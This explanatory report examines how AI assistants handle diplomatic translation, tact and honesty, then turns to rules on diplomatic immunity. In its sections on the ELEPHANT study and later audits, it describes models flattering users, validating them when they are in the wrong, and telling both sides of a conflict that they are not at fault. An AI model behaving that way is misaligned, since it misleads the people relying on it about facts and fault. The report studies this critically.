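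The right output therefore depends on what the official needs it for. If the official wants to quote the communiqué, the assistant should copy the official English text rather than retranslate it. An official who wants to know why a Chinese counterpart keeps citing 1979 needs the literal reading and a note about the verb. Both versions remain in use, as do the English and French texts of resolution 242, so a translation that shows only one leaves out the disagreement.

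### A name that takes a side

Japan administers a group of uninhabited islands in the East China Sea, which it calls the Senkaku Islands. China claims them and calls them the Diaoyu Islands. On 10 February 2025, the international service of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, reported in English on China's reaction to a Japan-US summit. Google's AI was translating the English subtitles into other languages in real time, according to a news agency report in the AI Incident Database's *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025).

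An NHK employee noticed that some of the Chinese subtitles read "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands". NHK ended the whole service that day. Its president, Nobuo Inaba, told reporters that "unstable translations" made the service unsuitable and that NHK urgently needed its own AI translation system (newspaper report in the AI Incident Database's *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report*, 2025).

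The reaction looks less extreme given an incident six months earlier. In August 2024 an NHK journalist reading the news in Mandarin left the script for about 20 seconds and said, among other things, that the islands belonged to China, as Ryall reported in the South China Morning Post. The government formally warned NHK that the broadcast had breached the Broadcasting Act, according to *NHK's Problems Related to International Radio Broadcasting, etc* (2024) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. A person caused this incident, which was much worse than the later one produced by the software. By the time of the later one, NHK had already promised that nothing like the first would happen again.

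OECD's *NHK Halts AI-Driven Multilingual Subtitles Over Translation Error* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, calls the output "incorrect and politically inappropriate". "Politically inappropriate" is fair, but "incorrect" is doubtful. "Diaoyu" is the ordinary Chinese name for the islands, and a language teacher would probably mark it as right. The subtitles even put the islands in a Japanese prefecture, which no Chinese official would do. The system used the name that most Chinese people write, but NHK needed the one that a Japanese public broadcaster would use in Chinese.

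NHK added Ukrainian subtitles to the service on 2 March 2022, about a week after Russia's full-scale invasion, according to ABU's *NHK WORLD-JAPAN introduces Ukrainian subtitles* (2022). A newsroom probably could not have recruited a round-the-clock team of Ukrainian translators in a week. Viewers lost these subtitles too when NHK ended the service three years later because of a Chinese noun.

### A message that Modi never wrote

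On 27 January 2026 the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, posted a message on X in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives. He was replying to President Mohamed Muizzu, who had sent good wishes for India's Republic Day. Modi promised that the two countries would keep working together and wished Maldivians prosperity and happiness.

Grok, the AI assistant built into X, mistranslated a post about the Maldives. Its version placed India's Independence Day celebrations in the Maldives and described the Maldivian government as "involved in the anti-India campaigns of the people" and at the forefront of the protests. NDTV's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM's Maldives Post, Inserts "Anti-India Campaigns"* prints both texts, which have almost nothing in common beyond India, the Maldives and a national day.

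Neither NDTV nor IANS (2026), an Indian news agency, gives a technical cause for Grok's mistranslation. The most likely cause is a shortage of training data, because Dhivehi has only a few hundred thousand speakers and its own script. Grok's version opens with "Sukuriyya", which looks like the Dhivehi for "thank you", and then refers to "this Sukuriya government", as though the word were the name of a ruling party. A model that recognises little of a text still has to produce a next word, and it tends to produce words that usually appear near the ones it recognised. Muizzu won the presidency in 2023 with the backing of an "India Out" campaign, so the model's training data probably included plenty of news about the Maldives and hostility to India.

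The English that both outlets give as Modi's actual words also seems slightly wrong. In it, Modi sends Muizzu greetings for India's own Republic Day, although both outlets explain that he was thanking Muizzu for his greetings. A hurried translator or another machine may have reversed the meaning, but nobody complained because the result was friendly.

A list of approved names would have fixed NHK's subtitles but not Grok's text, where nearly everything was wrong. Modi's post was public, and users soon flagged the translation, but if one ministry sends another a private note in Dhivehi, the only people able to see the mistake may work for the other government. Newer models may well handle Dhivehi better, but every model will still be weakest in some language.

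### Blunter than the ministry's own translators

Shifts of tone are harder to spot than invented protests. In *Distinguishing Translations by Human, NMT, and ChatGPT*, Jiang, Lv and Zhang (2023) looked for such shifts in English translations of 147 sets of remarks by Chinese foreign ministry spokespersons. They compared the ministry's own translation of each set with two they made in October 2023, one with Google Translate (a neural machine translation system, or NMT) and one with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT's free version at the time. In each translation, they counted 121 features of vocabulary and grammar, such as passives, hedges and evaluative adjectives.

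The ministry's English translations were the most formal of the three sets, with more words expressing resolve and fewer judgments. ChatGPT's were more casual and more openly evaluative. Google's and ChatGPT's translations were closer to each other than to the ministry's. On the scales the researchers built from these features, the two were on average 2.9 units apart, while ChatGPT's were 4.2 units from the ministry's and Google's were 4.7.

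Jiang and colleagues also trained five programs to tell the three kinds of translation apart, and each classified 90% to 100% of 30 test samples correctly. This result is weaker than it sounds because most of the test text had almost certainly appeared in the training data. The samples were 5,000-word blocks that started only 500 words apart, so neighbouring blocks shared 90% of their text, and they were split at random between training and testing.

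The examples are more informative than the scores. In one, a spokesperson criticises the United States for restricting travel against the advice of the World Health Organization. ChatGPT's translation includes "set a very bad precedent" and ends with "That's really unkind". Google's also includes "very bad" and "unkind", although it garbles an idiom into "with a very bad head". The ministry's human translator leaves out the bad precedent and ends with "Certainly not a gesture of goodwill". Since two separate systems produced "very bad" and "unkind", the original Chinese was probably that blunt and the human translator softened it.

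The same official translation mistakenly describes the American statements as "neither in line with the facts nor out of place", which literally means that they were appropriate. The spokesperson plainly meant what Google's translation has, "neither factual nor appropriate". ChatGPT made a worse mistake elsewhere when it wrote "Really afraid of chaos in the world!" for what appears to be a Chinese idiom about people eager to stir up trouble, which means roughly the opposite.

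The error rates are out of date because they come from 2023 systems, but it is still hard to find a reliable reference to judge translations against. Jiang and colleagues treat the ministry's English as reliable, but they also note that the ministry adjusts both the Chinese and the English before publishing them. A translation that differs from the official version may be bad, or it may accurately convey something the ministry preferred to tone down.

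### Official translations as an imperfect standard

In *'Translators and traitors'*, an analysis from the Australia-China Relations Institute in Sydney, Bell describes how far official English versions of Chinese foreign ministry statements can drift from the originals. Some are poor translations, and others translate an edited paraphrase instead of what the official said. The two versions may also be meant for different audiences, since the ministry writes its Chinese statements more for the public at home.

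Bell concludes from this that the official English may sometimes be the better guide to what Chinese diplomats told the other side, because it is written with less concern for the government's image at home. An accurate translation of the Chinese is still needed to know what Beijing said to its own citizens. But someone preparing a reply to Beijing should also read the official English, and consider whether a difference between the two might be informative before calling it an error.

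Some of Bell's warning signs also apply to machines. An out-of-place vivid image, like Google's "bad head", often means that the translator has taken an idiom literally. English that is much more precise than diplomats normally are may come from a translator who dislikes vagueness, a human form of the ambiguity collapse that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe. Bell also warns that the Chinese side may treat a vague phrase in a joint statement, such as "core interests", as a specific commitment that Beijing can later redefine. An assistant that translates the phrase correctly will not reveal this.

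An imperfect reference makes automatic scoring unreliable too. BLEU, a long-established measure, counts how many words and short sequences of words a translation shares with a reference translation. The English sentence about Taiwan in the 1979 communiqué has 24 words. If a machine changes only "acknowledges" to "recognizes", its translation still gets an extremely high score of about 88 out of 100, while a faithful version in different words could score close to zero. He and Ghassemiazghandi, in *A BLEU-Based Evaluation of ChatGPT's Chinese-to-English Translation*, likewise conclude that BLEU is a poor measure for politically nuanced text and that people have to evaluate it. Small comparisons such as Ranuntu and Qarimah's *Can AI Speak Diplomacy?*, which tested Google Translate, DeepL and ChatGPT on excerpts from two speeches, record what older systems could do and are too narrow to guide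 a ministry now.

### Does an evasive answer still look evasive?

Officials often read translations of foreign press conferences to find out what a leader avoided saying. *PolERo* (Ștefan and Nisioi, 2026) provides the most relevant data, although its subject is domestic politics in Romania. It contains 3,574 questions put to five Romanian presidents between 2001 and 2026, along with the answers, which trained annotators sorted into nine types. In one exchange, a journalist asks whether forests are a matter of national security, and the president replies that they are "a matter of national spirit". This is a deflection because it stays on topic but changes the question. A reader notices it mainly because the reply echoes the wording of the question. A translator who changed the phrase to "a national treasure" would keep the gist but remove that echo.

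Ștefan and Nisioi tested whether translated examples could replace Romanian ones for training a classifier. They used a small model from 2022 to translate a set of answers by American presidents into Romanian, trained a classifier on the translations, and tested it on real Romanian answers. It distinguished clear replies from ambiguous ones and refusals fairly well, scoring 0.67 out of 1, against 0.69 for a classifier trained on Romanian data. The gap was wider on the nine detailed types, where it scored 0.41 against 0.51. It caught 10% of deflections and 30% of answers that ignored the question altogether, while simpler classifiers trained in Romanian caught 41% and 50%.

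Ștefan and Nisioi conclude that translation preserves the content but distorts the cues that mark evasion. Their figures only partly support this. A classifier trained on the untranslated English did slightly worse on the Romanian answers than one trained on the translation, so much of the loss probably comes from differences between American and Romanian politics. The evidence is better for classifiers trained on Romanian answers and tested on American ones. Translating the same training answers into English lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.48 on the three broad classes and from 0.40 to 0.36 on the nine types.

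People also struggle to recognize deflection, and the annotators agreed much less about it than about whether an answer was clear. Results from a small 2022 translation model are weak evidence of how today's leading models would do. For now, it would be sensible to suspect that a translated press conference makes a leader sound more forthcoming than the original did, and to have someone who knows the language check any answer that matters.

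### Matching the safeguard to the failure

To keep names correct, the ministry or broadcaster writes a term list with the form it uses for each disputed place, office and government in each language, and the software enforces it. The list has to distinguish between speakers. NHK was reporting China's reaction, and if a Chinese spokesperson says "Diaoyu", changing it to "Senkaku" would falsify the quotation. A simple search and replace would make this mistake, but an assistant that can identify the speaker can usually avoid it. For agreed texts such as the 1979 communiqué, the list should include whole sentences in their official versions so that nobody translates them again.

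Back-translation is better at catching invented content. A second system translates the output back into the original language, and a person or program compares the result with the source. The protests in Grok's version would have appeared in the Dhivehi back-translation with nothing to match them in Modi's message. The second system should use a different model, since the same one may repeat its mistake, and the check is of little use if that model is also weak in Dhivehi. Back-translation also misses the problem with *chengren*, because "acknowledges" can be translated into Chinese as *chengren* and back as "acknowledges", which the official will see as a perfect match.

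If a model handles a language badly and nobody can check its translation, the assistant should say that it can't translate the text reliably, and show the original. A government that posts in a small language can also publish its own English version beside the original, so that readers have less reason to press the translate button.

Where a word has several defensible translations, the assistant should show the official the alternatives, with a short note on who prefers which. Models don't do this well unprompted. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a range of open models could identify the ambiguous sentences in a set of 5,712 short Chinese sentences, of which 2,414 were ambiguous. Many did about as well as random guessing, although asking them to reason step by step usually helped. The models also tended to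 translate ambiguous sentences using their most common reading.

Mo and colleagues found a more useful signal in the translations themselves. When a model translated the same sentence several times, the meanings varied more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones. Training a model to follow instructions reduced this variation and made the model overconfident. The models were fairly small and the sentences had no context, so the exact results won't carry over to a leading assistant translating a full communiqué. An official can still request ten separate translations of a sensitive sentence and look for the word that changes, which is probably more reliable than asking the assistant if it is sure. Agreement among the ten is weaker evidence that the sentence is clear, because a model can make the same choice every time.

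Governments should keep human interpreters for live talks on anything sensitive. A speaker has no time to read notes on alternative translations, and a listener reacts before anyone can check the wording by translating it back. In formal talks, each side also usually brings its own interpreter, who can catch the other interpreter's mistakes. Using a single AI service for both sides removes that check. Interpreters can still use AI to prepare vocabulary beforehand or, if the software is permitted in the talks, to keep a running transcript of names and figures.

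Not every mission can afford this, and without AI interpretation a small embassy may be unable to hold the conversation at all. Its diplomats can reduce the risk by speaking in short sentences without idioms, and by treating nothing as agreed until both sides have confirmed the names, numbers and promises in writing. If the assistant relays something startling, such as an accusation in the middle of a thank-you, the diplomat should ask the other side to rephrase it before replying.

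## Can an AI help officials save face and stay honest?

A diplomat who asks the other side to rephrase a startling remark, instead of answering it, gives the speaker a chance to withdraw it without embarrassment. This protects the speaker's face, the public standing that a person or state claims and others can uphold or damage. Many diplomatic courtesies serve the same purpose, and some work by leaving things unsaid. That is awkward for AI assistants, whose developers train them not to mislead people.

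### Face and politeness

The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the idea of face its modern form in a 1955 essay, *On Face-Work*, which defines it as "the positive social value a person effectively claims" in an encounter. People usually help one another save face, because a meeting in which somebody loses face becomes uncomfortable for everyone.

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in *Politeness* (1987), divided face in two. Positive face is the wish for other people's approval, which criticism threatens. Negative face is the wish to act without interference, which requests and orders threaten. The amount of politeness a speaker needs depends on the weight of the threat:

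$$W = D + P + R$$

Here $D$ is the social distance between the two people, $P$ is the hearer's power over the speaker, and $R$ is how serious an imposition their culture considers the act. As $W$ rises, speakers move from plain words to friendly ones, then to deference and apology, then to hints that the hearer can ignore. If $W$ is high enough, they say nothing. A second secretary can plainly ask a colleague down the corridor for a copy of a speech, but asking a foreign president to change the speech probably takes an intermediary and a hint.

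The standard objection to Brown and Levinson's theory is that it generalises from Western cases. They did draw on Tamil and on Tzeltal, a Mayan language, but critics argue that the speaker they describe, an individual guarding a private sphere against intrusion, is Western. Japanese speakers choose verb forms that mark rank even when the remark threatens nobody, such as saying that it is Saturday. In Chinese, pressing a guest to come to dinner is normally a sign of warmth, though under the theory it is an imposition.

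Diplomatic protocol also fits the formula badly. An embassy presents its compliments in a note of protest exactly as it does in a note of thanks, whatever the values of $D$, $P$ and $R$. The theory is more useful for the parts of a text that protocol leaves open, such as the wording of a refusal, a complaint or an expression of regret.

### The letter of the two sorries

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The crippled American plane landed at a Chinese military base without permission, and China detained its crew of 24.

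China's foreign minister met the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, on 4 April and demanded that the United States take full responsibility, apologise before China released anyone, and stop its surveillance flights along the coast, according to the minister's memoir (Tang, 2009, in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States*). Washington was willing to express regret but not to apologise. Darryl Johnson, then a senior State Department official, recalls in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) that the United States had apologised for bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade two years earlier because it had been at fault, and that apologising this time would have implied it was at fault again.

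The two governments negotiated a letter line by line. In the final text, *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang*, Prueher (2001) asked the minister to tell the Chinese people and Wang's family "that we are very sorry for their loss". Prueher was also "very sorry" that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance.

The two expressions don't admit the same amount. The words about the family are condolences, which anyone could offer at a funeral without admitting anything. The words about the landing come closer to an apology because they concern something the American crew did, but they cover only the missing clearance. Prueher blamed nobody for the collision and wrote that the full picture was "still unclear". Washington did concede a smaller point of wording. Secretary of State Colin Powell had insisted from the start that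 the collision was an "accident", not an "incident", but Prueher wrote "tragic incident" in the letter.

Both governments then put the letter into Chinese. The table follows the account in Time's *How a U.S. 'Apology' Was 'Found' in Translation*.

| "Very sorry" about | US embassy's Chinese | Chinese state media |
|---|---|---|
| the family's loss | *feichang wanxi*, extreme sympathy | *shenbiao qianyi*, a deep expression of apology or regret |
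| the landing without clearance | *feichang baoqian*, extremely sorry | *shenbiao qianyi* |

Accounts of the embassy's version differ slightly, but neither side used *daoqian*, the formal apology that President Jiang Zemin had demanded. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Very Sorry’ Proves to Be Key Phrase* reports that a senior US official credited the added "very" with breaking the deadlock. A Chinese language expert told the paper that *shenbiao qianyi* was "flexible, fuzzy" and that there would probably have been no way out without the character *qian*, which implies that the speaker is at fault. The embassy's phrase for the landing also contains that character.

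China agreed to release the crew on 11 April, and both governments claimed success. "There was nothing to apologize for," Powell said in Paris, while the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote that China's "firm struggle" had forced Washington to say "very sorry" (Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 11 April, 2001* (2001)). Neither government changed its position on the collision. At talks a week later, the head of the Chinese delegation still said the American plane had rammed the fighter (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Sino-US negotiation on the Air-collision Incident* (2001)). American surveillance flights resumed almost at once.

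### Was anyone deceived?

Neither government was misled, because each had argued over every line and knew how the other would present the result. The translator's introduction to Tang's memoir says the Chinese "chose to construe this as an apology".

Chinese newspaper readers are a harder case. Those who saw only *shenbiao qianyi* could easily have concluded, falsely, that the United States had admitted causing the crash. Chinese editors chose that phrase, but American officials must have expected something like it. Prueher later compared negotiating with China to building ladders so that the other side can climb down from an untenable position.

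On balance, the American side seems to have left Beijing room to exaggerate without deceiving anyone itself. The English text was public, and Powell openly denied that it was an apology. Some Chinese readers also noticed the gap. One company manager told the People's Daily website that American leaders should apologise on live television, though an official outlet had its own reasons to print that. If the embassy had written *daoqian* in its Chinese version while Powell denied apologising, the United States would itself have told the two publics contradictory things.

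### May an assistant write a misleading courtesy?

The argument against having an assistant write diplomatic courtesies is that they can lead people to believe something untrue, and an assistant should not deceive people.

Deceiving someone usually means intentionally getting them to believe something false. An embassy that renews "the assurances of its highest consideration" to a government it despises deceives nobody, because every diplomat knows the phrase is a formula. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a strict personal code of honesty with a similar exception for words that everybody knows not to take literally. The code also allows lies in the board game Diplomacy, where the players have agreed to them. Real diplomats have made no such agreement and remember who lied to them, so the exception covers little beyond the formulas of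 protocol.

An assistant can help to deceive another government without asserting anything itself, just as a clerk can help to deceive by knowingly typing up a forged certificate. People often reply that a draft in a minister's name is the minister's assertion, not the assistant's. This seems to show only that the assistant isn't lying, in the same way that a speechwriter who privately opposes a policy does not lie by writing a speech in favour of it.

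The reply also depends on a person adopting the text as their own. If an assistant answers an embassy's email by itself and falsely says that the minister hasn't seen the embassy's letter yet, no human has made that statement. Nor does the reply cover what an assistant tells its own user, because when an official asks whether a draft admits fault, the answer is the assistant's own statement.

### Where the limit lies

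Suppose a foreign minister has to cancel a visit to a neighbouring country because the governing coalition is about to collapse, which is still a secret. The minister happens to have a mild ear infection. An official asks an assistant for a courteous sentence cancelling the visit.

| Kind of wording | Draft | What the neighbour will believe | Write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | "The Minister will be unable to travel on 14 May." | There is a reason, and it is private | Yes |
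| Hedge | "It may be difficult to find a new date before the summer." | An early visit is unlikely | Yes, if true |
| Euphemism | "Domestic commitments require the Minister's presence." | Something is going on at home | Yes |
| Misleading implication | "The Minister has an ear infection, and doctors advise against flying." | The infection is the reason | No |
| False statement | "The Minister is in hospital." | The minister is seriously ill | No |

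Silence is honest here because the neighbour can see that the note gives no reason and can ask for one. It would be much less innocent if the ministry knew of a danger to the neighbour. The euphemism is vague but true, and the hedge is fine as long as the doubt is real or the reader will recognise it as a polite no.

An assistant should stop short of mentioning the ear infection. Every word may be true, but the sentence is meant to make the neighbour believe something false. One defence is that professional diplomats read a text for what it avoids, so they share responsibility for any wrong conclusion. That argument has some merit for a carefully negotiated communiqué, but much less for an unprompted medical detail, which gives the reader no reason to be suspicious.

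A "diplomatic illness" is a harder case because the custom is so old that it has a name. If the neighbour recognises it as an excuse, nobody is deceived even though the statement is false. The assistant usually can't know whether the neighbour will recognise it, but it rarely needs to know, because the euphemism about domestic commitments serves the same purpose. Offering that euphemism helps the official more than refusing and lecturing them about honesty.

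An absolute ban on false statements would still be wrong for diplomats. In January 1980, Canada helped six Americans leave Tehran on Canadian passports with a cover story about making a film, and few people think the Americans should have told the truth at the airport. But a ministry in that position has people who can write the false sentence and take responsibility for it. On this scale, the Hainan letter belongs with the euphemisms, so an assistant could have drafted it and stayed honest.

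### The developers' rules

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people hold themselves. Claude should not tell even white lies, or create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. Anthropic also condemns "epistemic cowardice", which includes giving deliberately vague answers "to avoid controversy or to placate people", and many diplomatic communiqués are vague for these reasons.

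These rules cover Claude's own sincere assertions. Anthropic exempts "performative" assertions, such as those in a persuasive essay, where Claude and the user both know that Claude isn't giving its own view. Anthropic's rules on harm cover whether Claude should help a user mislead somebody else. Anthropic also wants Claude to behave like a conscientious professional, who does not deceive third parties on a principal's behalf.

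OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Under the 2025 editions, the assistant should by default not mislead the user. This rule also covers "lying by omission", which means deliberately withholding a fact that would change the user's understanding. Users can explicitly waive the rule, but an instruction to be warm or supportive does not waive it.

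Both sets of rules appear to allow the silence, the hedge and the euphemism in a draft. They differ more on the ear infection and the hospital. Anthropic's standard about third parties suggests refusing both. OpenAI wrote its honesty rule to protect the user, so the answer depends on the Spec's other rules, and a false excuse for a cancelled visit does little harm. Training a model on written principles doesn't guarantee it follows them, so a ministry would do well to try all five sentences on the assistant it uses.

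### Whose face does the assistant protect?

By default, an assistant tends to protect the user's face. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) calls this social sycophancy, which includes flattery, agreement and a reluctance to correct the user.

They tested 11 models on everyday advice. One set of prompts contained 3,027 open questions, and another had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from cases in which the community had decided that they did. A third contained 3,777 statements that rested on a doubtful assumption. GPT-4o labelled whether each reply validated the user, avoided clear guidance, or accepted the user's framing of the problem. For the questions and the Reddit posts, the score on each measure is the model's rate minus the rate in replies written by people:

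$$S = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left(s_{\text{model}}(p) - s_{\text{human}}(p)\right)$$

Each $s$ is 1 if the reply to prompt $p$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and $|P|$ is the number of prompts. A score of 0 means the model protects face as often as people do.

On the open questions, the models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They were indirect in 84%, compared with 21%, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. On the Reddit posts, where the user was in the wrong, the models still protected the user's face 46 percentage points more often than people did.

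A model that validates a user may be applying a different standard of right and wrong, so Cheng and colleagues added a test that diplomats should find familiar. They had GPT-4o rewrite 1,591 conflicts from the other party's side. A model that applies its standard consistently should favour the same party, whichever one is asking. On average, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for the smallest Llama model.

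These figures need some discounting. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a short student audit by Wang, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. All the prompts were in English, and the verdicts came from a mostly Western forum. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge these limits and the older complaint that face theory is itself Western. They also accept that some cultures consider indirectness polite, as diplomats do.

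*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) repeated much of the study on newer models in November 2026. Each model received the same Reddit conflicts through the consumer app and through the API, which software developers use. The table gives the share of sycophantic results across all four measures.

| Model | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
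| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Klem and Peters did not subtract a human baseline, so these rates can't show whether models have improved since the original study, but they do show that a model's behavior can depend heavily on the product built around it. DeepSeek's model sided with both parties in 82.3% of conflicts through the API but only 43.0% in the app. A ministry that builds its own chatbot with its own system prompt is using a third product, and neither set of rates reliably predicts how that product will behave.

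Anthropic's figures for later models are lower, but they measure something narrower. Its audit scores unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition from 1 to 10, with lower scores better. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports averages of 1.60 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.77 for Opus 5. Contrition deserves more attention from foreign ministries than it gets, because a needless "we apologise" that is merely irritating in a chat window would have conceded the whole negotiation in April 2001.

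### Does flattery change decisions?

The best evidence that sycophancy may do less damage than people fear comes from economics. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants decisions ranging from investing money to supporting a public policy. Participants first said which way they leaned, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI gave them 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after the chat than those who had no chat. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed beforehand had predicted the reverse.

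Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect some flattery, discount it, and still learn from the facts. When they made the AI more sycophantic, chats narrowed differences of opinion less, but opinions still did not move further apart than without a chat. They also compared 102 other models and found no sign that newer ones were more sycophantic.

This is reassuring for an official who uses an assistant every day. It is less reassuring for a minister reading a briefing that staff three levels below wrote with an assistant's help, because the minister may not know there is anything to discount. People who used AI less than weekly also benefited less from the advice, and ministers may well use it that rarely.

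### Tact abroad, bluntness at home

ELEPHANT suggests a distinction that diplomats already make between tact towards another state and frankness with their own minister. An ambassador may thank a foreign government for a "useful exchange", then cable home that the meeting was a disaster. An assistant that uses the same friendly manner with everyone will soften the cable too, and the ministry will then negotiate in the belief that the meeting went better than it did.

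A general instruction won't fix this. When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating or less indirect, the replies lost all tact, even where some was appropriate. When they added "when it is appropriate to do so", the models applied the instruction to nearly every prompt or to almost none. Asking for two texts is probably safer, with one set of instructions for a courteous draft to the other side and another for a plain note to the official.

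For the Hainan letter, the plain note might have read: "This letter does not admit fault for the collision. Chinese media will probably present it as an apology. 'Very sorry' about the landing is the weakest point, because it concerns something our crew did." Bluntness here means stating the unwelcome facts first and clearly, which an assistant can do respectfully even in a very hierarchical ministry.

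The official can also test the assistant with reversed conflicts, as ELEPHANT does. Before relying on its view of who was at fault, the official should open a new conversation and describe the dispute as the other government would. For example, Johnson says the Chinese pilot flew too close and stalled under the American plane's wing, while Tang says the American plane turned suddenly and hit the fighter. If the assistant sides with each government in turn, it agreed with the first version only out of politeness.

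## What must an AI know about immunity, rank and names?

Unlike questions of tact, many questions about immunity have a right answer. Immunity is protection from the jurisdiction of the receiving state's courts, and the 1961 Vienna Convention sets out who has it and how far it extends. Both depend on a person's job, nationality and family ties, so a fluent general answer can easily be wrong about the person an official is asking about.

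### What immunity is for

According to the Convention's preamble, immunity exists "not to benefit individuals" but to let missions do their work as representatives of their states. Without it, a government could put pressure on another country by arresting its ambassador on an invented charge. In *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, an introduction written for the UN, Denza describes a state's own diplomats abroad as "in a sense hostages" to that state's respect for the rules.

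An assistant that remembers this purpose will avoid several popular mistakes.

| Article | Rule | Mistake a model may repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Local officers may not enter the mission unless its head consents | An embassy is foreign soil |
| 29 | The receiving state may not arrest or detain a diplomat | Police can hold a diplomat for a serious enough crime |
| 31 | Local courts may not try a diplomat, or hear a civil suit except over private land, an inheritance or outside business | A diplomat can never be sued |
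| 32 | Only the sending state can waive immunity, and it must do so expressly | A diplomat who agrees to stand trial can be tried |
| 39 | Immunity for private acts ends when the diplomat leaves, or after a reasonable time to do so | Once immune, always immune |
| 41 | Diplomats must obey local law | Local law does not apply to diplomats |

An embassy stands on the receiving state's territory, and that state's law applies inside it. Treating it as foreign soil is probably the most common mistake. A theft in the French embassy in Tokyo takes place in Japan, and a baby born there is not born in France. But Japanese police can't enter without the ambassador's consent. Even firefighters need it, whereas the 1963 convention on consular relations lets the receiving state assume consent when a consulate is on fire. An assistant that treats an embassy as foreign soil might tell someone sheltering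 in one that they have already left the country.

A diplomatic passport doesn't create immunity. How a person acquires immunity depends partly on the country. In Britain, it follows automatically from the person's appointment and arrival, without a minister having to grant it. American courts look for recognition by the State Department and treat the department's statement of a person's status as conclusive, according to *Privileges and Immunities of Foreign Officials and Diplomatic and Consular Premises*, part of a restatement of US foreign relations law.

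### One accident, seven drivers

Suppose a driver going home from a private dinner hits and kills a cyclist. The answers below apply if the sending state has not waived any immunity and no special agreement applies. Except where noted in the table, the driver is neither a national nor a permanent resident of the receiving state.

| Driver | Can the receiving state prosecute? | Can the cyclist's family sue there? | Rule |
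|---|---|---|---|
| First secretary | No | No | Article 31 |
| First secretary's spouse | No | No | Article 37(1) |
| Embassy office manager | No | Yes | Article 37(2) |
| Office manager's spouse | No | Yes | Article 37(2) |
| Embassy chauffeur, off duty | Yes | Yes | Article 37(3) |
| Consul | Yes | Yes | 1963 convention, Article 43 |
| First secretary who is a national of the receiving state | Yes | Yes | Article 38(1) |

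The answer for the office manager is split because governments compromised at the 1961 conference. Some wanted full immunity for administrative and technical staff, such as secretaries and translators, while others feared abuse. Denza recounts that the talks nearly failed before delegates accepted a British proposal, which gave these staff full protection from prosecution but let people sue them over acts outside their duties.

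Small changes to the facts can change the answers in the table. If the office manager had been delivering embassy papers, the family could not sue. If the consul had been on official business, the receiving state probably could not prosecute, but the family could still sue, because the 1963 convention makes an exception for road accidents. Agreements between two governments can also change the answers. Canada and the United States exchanged notes in 1993 that give each other's administrative staff the same immunity as diplomats, so in Ottawa the family could not sue an American office manager even for an accident off duty.

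Saying that a diplomat is immune is also rarely a complete answer. The receiving state can ask the sending state to waive immunity, and the US State Department's policy is to ask whenever a prosecutor would otherwise bring charges. If the crime is serious and the sending state refuses, the department requires the person to leave the country. The sending state's courts keep jurisdiction over the diplomat throughout. The United States also requires members of foreign missions to carry liability insurance, so a family that cannot sue the driver may still get some money.

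### The Harry Dunn case

Harry Dunn, a 19-year-old British motorcyclist, died on 27 August 2019 after a car hit him outside RAF Croughton, a base in England with American staff. The driver, Anne Sacoolas, later accepted that she had been on the wrong side of the road. Her husband belonged to the US administrative and technical staff at the base. The US government did not waive her immunity, and she flew home on 15 September.

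In the table above, she corresponds to the office manager's spouse, whom Britain could not prosecute. But in 1995 Britain had agreed to treat the base's employees as embassy staff only if the United States waived, in advance, their immunity from prosecution for acts outside their duties. According to ICLR's law report, *Regina (Charles) v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2020), the question was whether this waiver also covered the employees' families.

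Dunn's parents argued in the High Court that the Foreign Office had been wrong to accept her immunity. In *R Dunn v SOS for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs*, the judges Flaux and Saini (2020) reasoned that an employee and a spouse each have their own immunity under the Convention, even though the spouse has it only because of the marriage, so waiving one leaves the other in place. They also declined to infer a waiver for family members from the 1995 agreement. An early draft of the Convention would have allowed implied waivers in civil cases, but delegates rejected this in 1961, partly because nobody could be certain that the sending state had authorised one. The court dismissed the challenge on every ground but gave the parents permission to appeal, as UK Human Rights Blog's *High Court dismisses Harry Dunn challenge* (2020) reports.

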